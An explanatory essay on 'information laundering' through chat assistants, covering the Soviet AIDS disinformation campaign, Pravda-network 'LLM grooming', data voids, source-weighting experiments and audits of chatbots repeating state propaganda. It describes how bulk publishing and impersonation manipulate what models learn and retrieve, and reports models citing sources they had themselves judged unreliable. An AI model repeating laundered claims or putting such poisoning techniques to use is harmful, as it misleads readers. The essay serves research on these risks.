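# Do chat assistants lend neutral authority to fringe claims?

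## What is information laundering, and where would a chat assistant fit in it?

Information laundering, a term adapted from money laundering, means passing a doubtful claim through a series of outlets until it looks respectable and readers can no longer see where it began. Researchers have mostly applied the term to propaganda, conspiracy theories and hate speech that start on obscure or disreputable sites and end up in ordinary news and conversation. In recent years, chat assistants and AI search summaries have become a new kind of outlet between such sites and the public. Chat assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are AI products that answer questions in prose, often after searching the web. AI search summaries, such as Google's AI Overviews, are machine-written answers that a search engine places above its links. Both give readers a single even-toned text in place of a set of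 named publications. If people take that text as neutral, a claim that few would believe on its original site could become believable in the answer.

The suspicion that a machine might launder information predates chat assistants. Adam Klein (2017), in *Hate Speech in the Information Age*, described how search engines, political blogs and social networks turn hate speech, an "illegitimate currency", into something that people accept as knowledge from the web. In this theory, hate groups build sites that look educational, scientific or even spiritual, and a person searching for information can land on one without realising who runs it. The group's ideas gain standing from what they are linked with online, a "borrowed network of associations". Klein also holds that the search engines and networks launder hate speech "unwittingly".

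Meleshevich and Schafer (2018), in *Online Information Laundering*, worked out the comparison with money. A criminal has to get dirty cash into the financial system, then move it between banks and companies until nobody can trace the owner, and finally turn it into an asset that yields respectable-looking funds. Anti-money-laundering specialists call these stages placement, layering and integration, and each has a counterpart in the spread of a false story:

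- **Placement** is the first posting, on a website or account that hides who is behind it. Fake accounts serve as shell companies, cheap and disposable. Older accounts with an innocent history are worth more. "Jenna Abrams", a Twitter persona that Twitter linked to the Kremlin-funded Internet Research Agency, dated from 2014 and posted on plenty of apolitical subjects, and established publications often quoted "her".
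- **Layering** is the movement from there to more credible outlets, through middlemen or through chains of citation. Rumours about the murder of Seth Rich, a Democratic Party staffer, went from the message boards Reddit and 4chan to the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, then to the conspiracy site InfoWars and later to Fox News.
- **Integration** comes when trusted news organisations adopt the story, or when large numbers of real people spread it.

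Meleshevich and Schafer believe a rumour is almost impossible to combat once it reaches the mainstream, though they give no figures for this and concede that proving the influence of disinformation on anyone is "an enormous undertaking".

In *Information Laundering in Germany*, written for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, Carrasco Rodríguez (2020) traced five pro-Kremlin stories through 97 articles in German, Russian and English. Each story involved between 7 and 46 outlets, with an average of 18. The study covered only cases involving Russian official media, so the average describes state-backed campaigns and probably not rumours in general. Its definition of laundering is also narrower than most. An outlet must distort the story, for instance through a slanted translation or a misleading headline, and plain reposting doesn't count. A chat assistant nearly always rewrites what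 it finds, so it would seldom count as plain reposting.

### The AIDS rumour, 1983 to 1987

The best-documented case from before AI is the false story that the US Army made the AIDS virus at Fort Detrick, its biological research centre in Maryland. Researchers have since traced HIV to related viruses in African apes and monkeys, and estimate that the main strain passed into humans around 1908.

Placement happened in New Delhi in July 1983, when *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet daily, ran a letter from an anonymous "well-known American scientist and anthropologist" under the headline "AIDS may invade India". Kathleen Bailey, then a senior intelligence official at the US State Department, explained the choice of paper in *Soviets Sponsor Spread of AIDS Disinformation* (1987). Western journalists insist on a proper source, so Soviet services would arrange for a friendly newspaper in a developing country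 to publish a story first, and Soviet media would then cite that newspaper. Almost nobody picked up the *Patriot* story, and it did not resurface for two years.

Layering began in the autumn of 1985. *Operation “Denver”*, by Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring of the Wilson Center, published a telegram of 7 September in which the KGB asked Bulgarian intelligence to help spread the claim. The telegram refers to facts already cited in the press of developing countries, "in particular India", meaning the letter in *Patriot*, a paper the KGB used as a front. On 30 October the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* repeated the story and named *Patriot* as its source.

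*Disinformation squared* (Geissler and Sprinkle, 2013) reconstructs what happened next from archives and private papers. John Seale, a London venereologist, wrote in August 1985 that the virus probably came from a monkey. He then read the Soviet articles and, by his own later account, began to consider seriously that someone had made it. On 26 December, Moscow Radio told its English-speaking listeners that Dr John Seale of Britain had concluded that the virus was artificial. Moscow was now crediting a British doctor with a claim that Soviet articles had already made. The following year Jakob Segal, a retired biologist in East Berlin, and his wife Lilli supplied a technical-looking paper on the Fort Detrick theory. Bailey wrote that a layman could not judge the paper, copies of which circulated at a summit of non-aligned states in Harare.

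The story reached the integration stage on 26 October 1986, when the *Sunday Express*, a right-wing London tabloid, published it. A major wire service carried it within hours, and within weeks it had appeared in leading newspapers in more than 30 countries. East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023), a short history of the campaign, dates the peak to 30 March 1987, when the CBS Evening News briefly relayed the Soviet allegations without comment.

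Bailey had only one anecdote to suggest that the story's route made people believe it. In November 1986 an African government official berated her, saying America had created the virus, and asked why so many newspapers would print such a thing if it were untrue. He changed his mind after she explained where the story came from and what leading scientists, including Soviet ones, had said about it. This fits the theory of laundering, in which people believe a claim because of the number and standing of the outlets that carry it, and stop believing it once they see the original source. But it is one conversation, reported by Bailey, whose job was to fight the rumour, and she gave him the scientific rebuttal along with the history. People may also have believed the story because it appealed to them. Bailey herself thought many Africans might welcome another account of the disease, since they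 felt the world was blaming them for it, and East Carolina University calls a receptive audience the key to any successful campaign. Separating the effect of the outlet from the effect of what people already wanted to believe would require showing similar readers the same claim with its source visible and with its source hidden. Nobody did that in 1986, but the experiment is feasible with chat assistants.

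### How an assistant composes an answer

A chat assistant can draw on two stores of information. One is what its language model retains from training. A language model is a program that developers train on an enormous body of text by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment of a word. Each prediction slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, which end up holding much of what the text contained, but not as separate documents. If a claim appeared often enough in the text, the assistant can repeat it in fluent prose, usually with no record of whether it came from a medical journal or a forum.

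The other store is the web, which an assistant uses through retrieval, searching for documents and writing its answer from them. Software turns the user's question into one or more search queries, fetches pages, and places passages from them in the model's input beside the question. The product usually attaches some links to the answer. The model still relies on memory to interpret the passages and fill gaps between them. A reader generally can't tell which store a given sentence of the answer came from.

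*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compares Google's traditional results with five AI search products. It describes the traditional results as verbatim snippets from about ten ranked pages, each standing on its own, while the AI products can merge material from tens of pages into one text. Merging tends to remove source cues, the signs of who is speaking, such as an outlet's name, that readers use to judge a claim.

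If both kinds of search had existed in November 1986, someone could have asked each where AIDS came from. The results page would have shown a line from a medical journal, one from the *Sunday Express* and perhaps one from *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, each under its own name, though a reader might have ignored the names. A prose answer could have read, "Most scientists think the virus came from African monkeys, though some researchers have suggested that it originated in a laboratory." Every word would have been accurate, but the reader would not have learned that "some researchers" meant the Segals and Dr Seale.

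The difference is one of degree, since Klein's theory was about search pages, which name their sources, and many assistants also show links. But the sources themselves differ too. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), a large comparison of Google Search, Gemini and AI Overviews, found the AI systems significantly less likely to retrieve popular websites or those of educational and government institutions. The sites they retrieve instead aren't necessarily worse, since a small specialist site can be better than a famous one. The study also found that AI search varies more between runs of the same query, so two people who ask the same question may get answers based on different pages, and a researcher who checks only once sees just one of several possible answers.

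### When does passing a claim on count as laundering?

An assistant has laundered a claim if the claim came from a low-credibility source, reached the reader without that origin being clear, and is believed more than it would have been at the source. A low-credibility source is an outlet with a record of publishing falsehoods or hiding who controls it. The extra belief is the credibility gain, and it is the hardest condition to establish because it requires a comparison with how much similar readers would have believed the original.

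Many bad answers do not meet this test. An assistant that invents a falsehood has no source to hide. If it writes that a Russian state broadcaster alleges something, a reader who wrongly believes the claim does so knowing where it came from. If the reader is not persuaded, the assistant has transmitted the claim but not laundered it. The first condition concerns the claim's original source, which may differ from the one the assistant cites. An assistant citing the *Sunday Express* in 1986 would have been citing an established newspaper, and checking only the link would have revealed little wrong.

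These conditions form a chain. Someone asks a question that touches on the claim, the assistant retrieves the claim or reproduces it from memory, the answer passes it on with its origin obscured, and the reader gives it credit and perhaps repeats it to others. The rates at each link multiply. For illustration, if an assistant passed on a fringe claim with its source hidden in one relevant answer out of ten, and one in five readers of those answers believed the claim more as a result, laundering would occur in one relevant exchange out of fifty. A high rate at one link therefore doesn't show how common laundering is unless the other rates are known. Propagandists may target the early links by publishing on topics that have little reliable material, or by publishing in bulk for language models to absorb. At the later links, readers may credit and repeat the claim partly because they regard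 machines as more objective than people.

Here, a fringe claim is one that starts in low-credibility sources and lacks support from reliable evidence at the time it circulates. A few such claims turn out to be true. In the early 1980s it was reasonable to ask whether HIV had escaped from a laboratory or contaminated a vaccine. Geissler and Sprinkle point to a partial precedent, a monkey virus that had got into polio vaccines given to hundreds of millions of people between 1955 and 1962. Both possibilities became less plausible as evidence for a natural origin accumulated. The *Patriot* letter's accusation was unreasonable even in 1983, because its anonymous writer named a culprit without evidence. Genuine material can also come from a source that readers distrust. The emails that Russian intelligence stole from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman in 2016 were real, but according to Meleshevich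 and Schafer, they were released through intermediaries such as WikiLeaks because readers might have dismissed them as fabrications on a Russian site.

None of the three conditions requires intent. Some laundering is deliberate. A propagandist picks the first outlet, arranges the citations and hopes that a paper like the *Sunday Express* will repeat the claim. Darren Linvill, who studies Russian disinformation at Clemson University, told ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, that people are more likely to believe a message if it seems to come from an "unbiased source", and campaigns of this kind set out to find one. Laundering can also happen without anyone planning it, and Selvage and Nehring give a small example from the history of the AIDS campaign. Most accounts call the campaign Operation Infektion, a name that goes back to a former East German intelligence officer whose office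 was not directly involved. Selvage and Nehring found the word nowhere in the East German or Bulgarian files on AIDS, where the code name is "Denver". Journalists had repeated the wrong name in good faith until it spread across the internet.

Geissler and Sprinkle concluded that many people who spread the AIDS story were apparently independent believers. They also concluded that East German intelligence did not direct Jakob Segal, the story's most inventive advocate, though they could not rule out some KGB influence. An assistant that encountered such a story today would be drawing on both propagandists and sincere believers. Blocking known propaganda outlets would exclude *Patriot* but not the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*, where Dr Seale made his case.

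## How do fringe claims reach an assistant's answer?

A fringe claim can enter an answer through the model's training data or through retrieval. Training data matters even for assistants that can search the web, because they often answer without searching. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, by Strauss, Yang and colleagues, examined about 14,000 logged conversations with search-enabled assistants. Google's Gemini fetched nothing for 34% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o fetched nothing for 24%. These are older models, and current products may search more or less often.

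### What a model absorbs in training

Most companies keep their training data secret, so researchers study the public archives that many developers draw on. Common Crawl, one of the largest, releases a copy of roughly two billion web pages each month. In April 2026 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit of Common Crawl. It mainly examined the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish enormous numbers of articles. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site. A year later it held about 40,000, which is still only one page for every 50,000 in a single monthly crawl.

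A page in Common Crawl may never reach a model, since developers filter and deduplicate what they take. DFRLab tested for this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without the extra training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. The researchers typed in the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model produced the rest. They couldn't run a useful test on Pravda, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Older material gave mixed results:

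- The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.
- It reproduced nothing from "Reliable Russian News", part of another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.
- Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms, had reached the archive as empty shells, because the crawler doesn't run the scripts that load their text. Press releases on the same network loaded normally, and the model could recite one from a Chinese state broadcaster.

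Verbatim recall probably depends on how often the same passage recurs in the training data, so the second result doesn't rule out that the model learned the site's claims in other words. The first result shows that the model can finish RT's article, but not that an assistant built on the model would endorse the laboratory story, since the training data may also have contained rebuttals. DFRLab predicts that the Pravda material will "almost certainly" skew future answers, but its audit could not test this.

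*State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, gives better evidence that training text changes answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and nearly 200,000 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought, then looked for long overlapping passages in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so most of the official wording had lost its official source before any developer collected it.

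To measure the effect, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, a small open model whose original training data included little Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news on the same events and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news answered no, citing the "people's democracy".

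Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model in this way, so the researchers compared its answers to the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators who did not know which answer was which found the Chinese one more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons, according to Waight and colleagues' project website. Across 37 countries, models also gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. That pattern is a correlation, and people who write in Chinese might be more favourable to China even without state propaganda. Waight and colleagues concede that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence best explains all of them together. I would add that this is limited evidence about fringe claims, because they measured how favourable the answers were rather than whether the answers repeated specific fabricated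 stories.

### What a search finds

Specific stories, especially recent ones, are more likely to reach an answer through retrieval. Retrieval works worst in a data void, a topic with so little reliable material that poor sources dominate search results. In January 2025, after a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih, Russian state media claimed that it had killed a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen. Denmark's military denied having any such instructor. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, notes that the name had previously appeared online only as that of an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America. Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks falsehoods. Its analysts found that several chatbots repeated the story as fact.

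The example shows why a narrow question is risky. When an assistant searches for Jepp Hansen's name to answer a question about him, the best matches are pages telling the false story, because few other people have reason to write about a man who doesn't exist. A question about the massacre in Bucha brings up plenty of good reporting, because newspapers around the world covered it at length. When NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about Bucha, all but China's DeepSeek correctly blamed Russian forces.

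According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, also found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. The lack of a rebuttal may therefore harm both an assistant's search results and what later models learn.

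Some voids last only hours. On 20 October 2026 a fake video falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes NewsGuard tests in which Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation by the next morning. News organisations had little time to publish anything better. Other voids cover whole languages. Sadeghi cites tests by the *Times* of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda sites in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

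Publishers can deepen a void by keeping AI companies out. A paywall hides text from any crawler without a subscription or licence, and many sites also turn crawlers away through robots.txt, a file listing the crawlers a site disallows. Among sites with such a file, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Those figures cover both crawlers that gather training data and crawlers that fetch pages for live answers. The most direct figure for retrieval alone is from BuzzStream, a digital PR firm, which found that 71% of major news sites block retrieval crawlers, as cited in a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2026). Blocking is far less common on the wider web, where *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found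 that only about 6% of sites block the crawlers that fetch pages for AI search.

It is harder to tell how much good reporting goes missing from answers as a result. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, some publishers license access to one company and block the others, and a story behind one newspaper's paywall is often free elsewhere. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) still found that most of the sources assistants cited were highly credible. I suspect blocking matters most for stories that only one or two good outlets covered, because losing a single page can leave few or no good sources to find.

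AI companies themselves also change the mix of sources. Writers at Lawfare, a website on law and national security, call this "invisible source skew" and report that ChatGPT appears to have abruptly stopped drawing on Reddit more than once, without announcement.

### When one source looks like many

An assistant that finds the same claim on five pages has better evidence only if the pages' writers reached it separately. Suppose an outlet is twice as likely to run a true story as a false one. Five outlets that each ran a story after checking it independently would multiply the odds that it is true by 2⁵, or 32, but five copies of one outlet's article would multiply them by only 2. A model or a person that treated the five copies as independent would be far too confident.

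Propagandists have long exploited this, as Moscow Radio did by citing Dr Seale. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) describes a current case from research at Demos, a British think tank. AI models cited content from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation under sanctions, through 437 links across a group of sites that reinforced one another. Demos calls the technique "synthetic laundering". The Pravda network, too, mostly republishes claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Sadeghi writes that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but were repeating the same stories from other propaganda sites.

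Companies now sell generative engine optimisation, which aims to make AI systems more likely to retrieve, cite or summarise particular material, much as search engine optimisation aims to raise a page in Google's results. Miller counts more than 50 companies in the field and puts its market value in 2025 at about $1 billion. Propagandists can use these services, as can businesses promoting accurate information about their products.

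Copying can also mislead when nobody intends it. An assistant searching the newspapers that repeated the *Sunday Express* story about AIDS would have found what looked like worldwide agreement.

### Can models weigh their sources?

This would matter little if models reliably discounted poor sources. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested whether they do, using invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters that no model could know about from training. They had GPT-4o write documents in the style of seven sources, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the *New York Times* down to the message board 4chan, fan fiction and unsigned conspiratorial rants. They labelled each document with its supposed source and instructed the models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

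The test has three tasks. In the first, the only relevant document is a poor source, and the model should answer that it doesn't know. In the second, a good source and a poor one give different figures, and the model should choose the figure from the good source. In the third, the model writes a factual summary from both sources and should leave out anything found only in the poor one. The failure rates below are for tests with 4chan as the poor source and *Britannica* as the good one.

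| Model | 4chan alone | 4chan contradicts *Britannica* | Summary from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |

The first column reproduces a data void on a small scale. OpenAI's o3 almost always repeated 4chan's figure when it had no other document, but almost always gave *Britannica*'s when it had both. The models could also use a source after labelling it unreliable. In one run, Gemini's written reasoning described a document as fan fiction, to be used "with caution", but its summary named a grant programme that appeared only in that document.

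Ahdritz and Kleiman acknowledge that the models sometimes suspected the material was fictional, and that real searches return far more than two relevant documents. They also ran the contradiction task on 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, with a harmless invented detail added to each. GPT-4o failed on 28.8% of the news pairs, compared with an average of 20.3% on the invented documents. Gemini failed on 24.0%, compared with an average of 9.3%. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that similar writing styles made the sources harder to tell apart. If so, a propaganda site that imitates a local newspaper should be harder to discount than a 4chan post.

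Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, measured how far a named source moves a model's answer. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a particular news site had given a figure that was a third, a half, one, two or three times the true value, and then asked again. The experiment covered 13 models, up to GPT-5, and 132 real news sites of varying reliability and popularity, in nearly 670,000 trials.

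The size of an update is |P₁ − P₂|, where P₁ is the model's first answer and P₂ is its second. "Source discernment" is the rank correlation between that size and the site's reliability. It would be 1 for a model that always changed its answer more for more reliable sites, and about 0 for one that ignored reliability. The 13 models scored between 0.019 and 0.06. Given two sites, they changed their answers more for the more reliable one only 51% or 52% of the time. Popularity had about twice the influence of reliability, though both were weak.

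Newer and larger models were better at judging claims, but no better at judging their sources. GPT-5 kept a correct first answer 92% of the time when shown a wrong figure, but its source discernment was 0.032. Such a model can resist a falsehood that contradicts what it learned in training, but this ability doesn't help with an event it has never encountered. Across the datasets, models also used new information best on subjects where they were already accurate.

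The models' poor source discernment is only partly due to ignorance. When the researchers had models rate each site before answering again, the ratings agreed moderately well with the experts' (a correlation of 0.41). Source discernment was still only 0.089 under that instruction, because the models often failed to act on their own ratings. I think the questions may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Many were trivia, such as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. A good newspaper has no special knowledge of such facts, and a fringe site has no reason to lie about them.

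Models show more of what they have learned about outlets when asked directly about credibility. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed models screenshots of the same articles under different mastheads and asked whether the source was trustworthy. One model's ranking of eight outlets closely matched professional ratings (a correlation of 0.88). A respected masthead also made up for warning signs in the article, which suggests that impersonating a trusted outlet could work well. In NPR's test in July 2026, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, but the story had come from a video impersonating the magazine. ChatGPT did better in the same test, pointing out that the figures for a Taiwanese petition seemed to originate in Chinese state media. Current assistants can evidently question a source unprompted, at least some of the time.

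### Grooming or data voids?

Researchers disagree about why Kremlin material turns up in assistants' answers. One explanation is LLM grooming, which means publishing material in bulk so that language models will learn it or retrieve it. The Pravda network publishes tens of thousands of articles a week across about 150 sites, and Sadeghi argues that its purpose is to infect AI models rather than to reach human readers. She quotes John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, telling a Moscow audience in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Her employer, NewsGuard, sells data for protecting AI systems against such campaigns, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

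*LLMs grooming or data voids?* argues that assistants cite Pravda sites when they can find little else, rather than because grooming has worked. If it had worked, the researchers reason, Pravda links should appear in answers to all sorts of questions. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, 14 were replies to NewsGuard's very specific questions and 20 were replies to questions that the researchers had written to match details found only in Pravda stories. None were replies to the three questions about well-known, widely debunked claims.

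This study is decent evidence about where the risk lies, but it is small, and nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. It also counted links, which are weak evidence about training. Common Crawl held only 37 pages from Pravda's English site in November 2024, so models available in April 2025 had probably got little of the network's content from that archive.

The prediction doesn't separate the two explanations cleanly either, because a competent groomer would aim for the voids. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to influence chatbots by targeting data voids. Riddle, a website on Russian affairs, likewise sees no contradiction between the study's findings and NewsGuard's. I agree. A void explains why an assistant was exposed to a bad source, and grooming is one explanation of how the source got there. In the Talarico case, the assistants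 repeated a Russia-linked fabrication, but the Council on Foreign Relations says it is unclear whether the fabrication's makers were targeting AI models or just benefited from them.

To judge the effect of the bulk publishing, researchers need to find out whether an answer would have been different without it. For retrieval, they could remove the network's pages from the search results and ask again. If the assistant still repeated the claim using other sites, the network had added little. For training, they could switch off web search and compare models trained before and after the network's material entered the archives, or repeat the *Nature* experiment with Pravda articles in place of Chinese ones. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) takes a more controlled approach by creating its own voids. Two of its researchers drafted 90 harmless narratives, and the team kept 56 for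 an experiment on several web-searching models. Because the researchers planted the material themselves, they know what was available on each topic before and after. They can't learn from this experiment how often ordinary users ask questions that lead into a void, which would take usage data from the AI companies.

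## How often do assistants repeat fringe claims or cite fringe sources?

AI companies publish little about what their users ask, so researchers measure the problem with audits. They pick false claims already in circulation, ask several assistants about them and count the bad answers. Published rates of bad answers range from 5% to 57%, largely because the teams asked different questions and defined a bad answer differently. In the most recent broad test, which NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026, chat assistants clearly rejected false claims about three-quarters of the time.

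### Repeating a false claim

NewsGuard has run audits of this kind since at least June 2024. It withheld the scores of the ten chatbots in that year's test, saying the problem was pervasive across the industry. In March 2025 it published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network. Its analysts asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, in words that assumed it was true, and posing as a propagandist who wanted help spreading it. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of answers.

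The April 2025 test in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* was partly a response to that figure. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 each received the 13 questions in eight separate sessions, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%). Four of these used the link to support a false claim, and about ten presented Pravda's version as one of several "conflicting reports". Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified, but just one labelled a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. The most likely cases of laundering are the answers that endorsed Pravda's claim or treated it as one side of a dispute, about 14 in all (3% of the total).

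The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its coding rules, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers as failures even though they flagged the claim as disinformation. The obscure questions probably can't explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%, because five of the 13 questions in the April test came from NewsGuard's own report. If the chatbots had failed on 33% of those and answered everything else correctly, the overall rate would have been about 13%. The rest of the gap must come from the choice of chatbots, the coding, or which five questions the researchers borrowed.

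Publishing test questions can spoil them for repeat testing, because companies fix the answers that auditors show them. After the NPR test, Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR had shared, and Google said it had already updated some responses. But if auditors keep the questions secret, outsiders can't check the results.

In September 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots had stopped declining to answer its questions about false news stories. In August 2024 the ten chatbots it tested had declined 31% of these questions and repeated the falsehood in 18% of answers. A year later they declined none and repeated the falsehood in 35%, while correct answers rose from 51% to 65%. By then most chatbots could search the web, so they no longer had to reply that an event was too recent for them. If nothing else had changed, slightly more than half of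 the questions that chatbots used to decline would now be getting false answers.

This time NewsGuard named the products. *Miami Herald* columnist Andres Oppenheimer reported false claims in 10% of Claude's answers, 17% of Gemini's, 40% of ChatGPT's and Meta's, and 57% of those from Inflection's Pi. Each chatbot answered about 30 questions, so Claude gave about three bad answers, and a repeat of the test could easily have produced one or six. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Claude's three and Pi's 17. An industry average is therefore a poor guide to the risk of using any one product.

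### Compared with ordinary search

NPR's test is valuable because it covered both chat assistants and search engines, which also return false stories and are where people would probably look up a rumour if they didn't ask an assistant. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China or Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading question ("why did this happen?") about each. They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR then collected the first page of links from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, along with the AI search summaries from the first three.

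To count as a debunk, an answer had to open with an accurate reply or an immediate challenge to the false premise, accurately analyse the premise or its sourcing at some point, and reach the correct conclusion. NPR classed an answer that did none of these as a complete failure and anything in between as "muddled". By this fairly strict standard, the assistants debunked about three-quarters of the claims. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine "would be ecstatic". One of the debunked claims concerned a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia shelled in June 2026. Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, but when the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six assistants corrected the question.

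For the comparison with search, NPR counted an assistant's answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. A page of links failed if every relevant result on it repeated the false story uncritically. That rule is generous to search engines, because a page with nine false stories and one correction would pass, and the reader would still have to pick the right link. The assistants still failed less often than the search engines. However, results from Yandex, a Russian company, may have raised the failure rate for search as a whole, so the assistants' advantage over Google alone could be smaller.

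AI search summaries debunked most of the false claims, but fewer than the chat assistants did, and they failed to challenge a falsehood more often than the ordinary links did. Google's AI Overviews usually debunked the claim, Bing's summaries usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed an AI Overview for 27 of the 30 queries, while Bing showed a summary for fewer than half. People also have less choice about seeing these summaries than about using a chat assistant. Google's users cannot opt out of AI Overviews, so someone who only wanted links may read the summary first.

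Google's spokesman, Davis Thompson, disputed the method. He said that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the queries were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. The point about links is partly fair for a summary, which sits directly above a list of links, but it assumes that people read on. The objection about rarity applies to almost every audit in this field, and NPR's data can't show whether the queries were typical.

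NPR also found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at rates broadly similar to those in the search links. These sources appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. This is consistent with bad sources leading to bad answers, but some topics may have had worse coverage, which would make both more likely.

### Citing a propaganda source

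Several audits measure how often assistants link to propaganda outlets rather than how often they make false statements. Maristany de las Casas's *Talking Points*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank, put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in July 2025. The questions were in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Around 18% of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. The rate was about 11% for neutral questions and 24% for those written to elicit pro-Russian material.

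*AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026), published by the Washington policy institute FDD, reported a much higher figure, finding "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers. Between 1 October and 12 November 2025, FDD's researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini roughly 180 questions on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions over Taiwan. A third of the questions were neutral, and the rest favoured one side or the other. Every question ended with the instruction "Cite your sources", which probably produced more links than an ordinary conversation would.

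The result depends heavily on FDD's list of outlets, which its experts classified by hand. The most cited was Al Jazeera, with 228 citations. Siskind argues that it belongs on the list because the Qatari government provides most of its funding, members of the ruling family run it and Qatar has little press freedom. Others would regard it as a major news organisation with a political slant, particularly on Qatar, and would not put it in the same class as a network of fake news sites. FDD found that 57% of more than 500 answers cited a listed outlet, so even if every Al Jazeera citation came from a different answer, at least about a tenth of the answers must have cited another outlet on the list. The list also includes Singapore's Channel News Asia, Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* and official sources such as the Kremlin's website and the Chinese constitution. One of FDD's neutral questions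 asks for Russia's stated justifications for invading Ukraine. The Kremlin's website is the best available source for that answer, but FDD would count a link to it as propaganda.

Some of the findings don't depend on the disputed outlets. Pravda and TASS, a Russian state news agency, appeared in citations for 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine. When the researchers asked for the latest casualty figures in the war, Claude cited Pravda, although the first 100 Google results for the same words didn't link to it. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* concludes that Pravda links appear almost exclusively on niche topics. The casualty question counts against that conclusion because it is an ordinary question about a heavily covered war, though reliable casualty figures are scarce.

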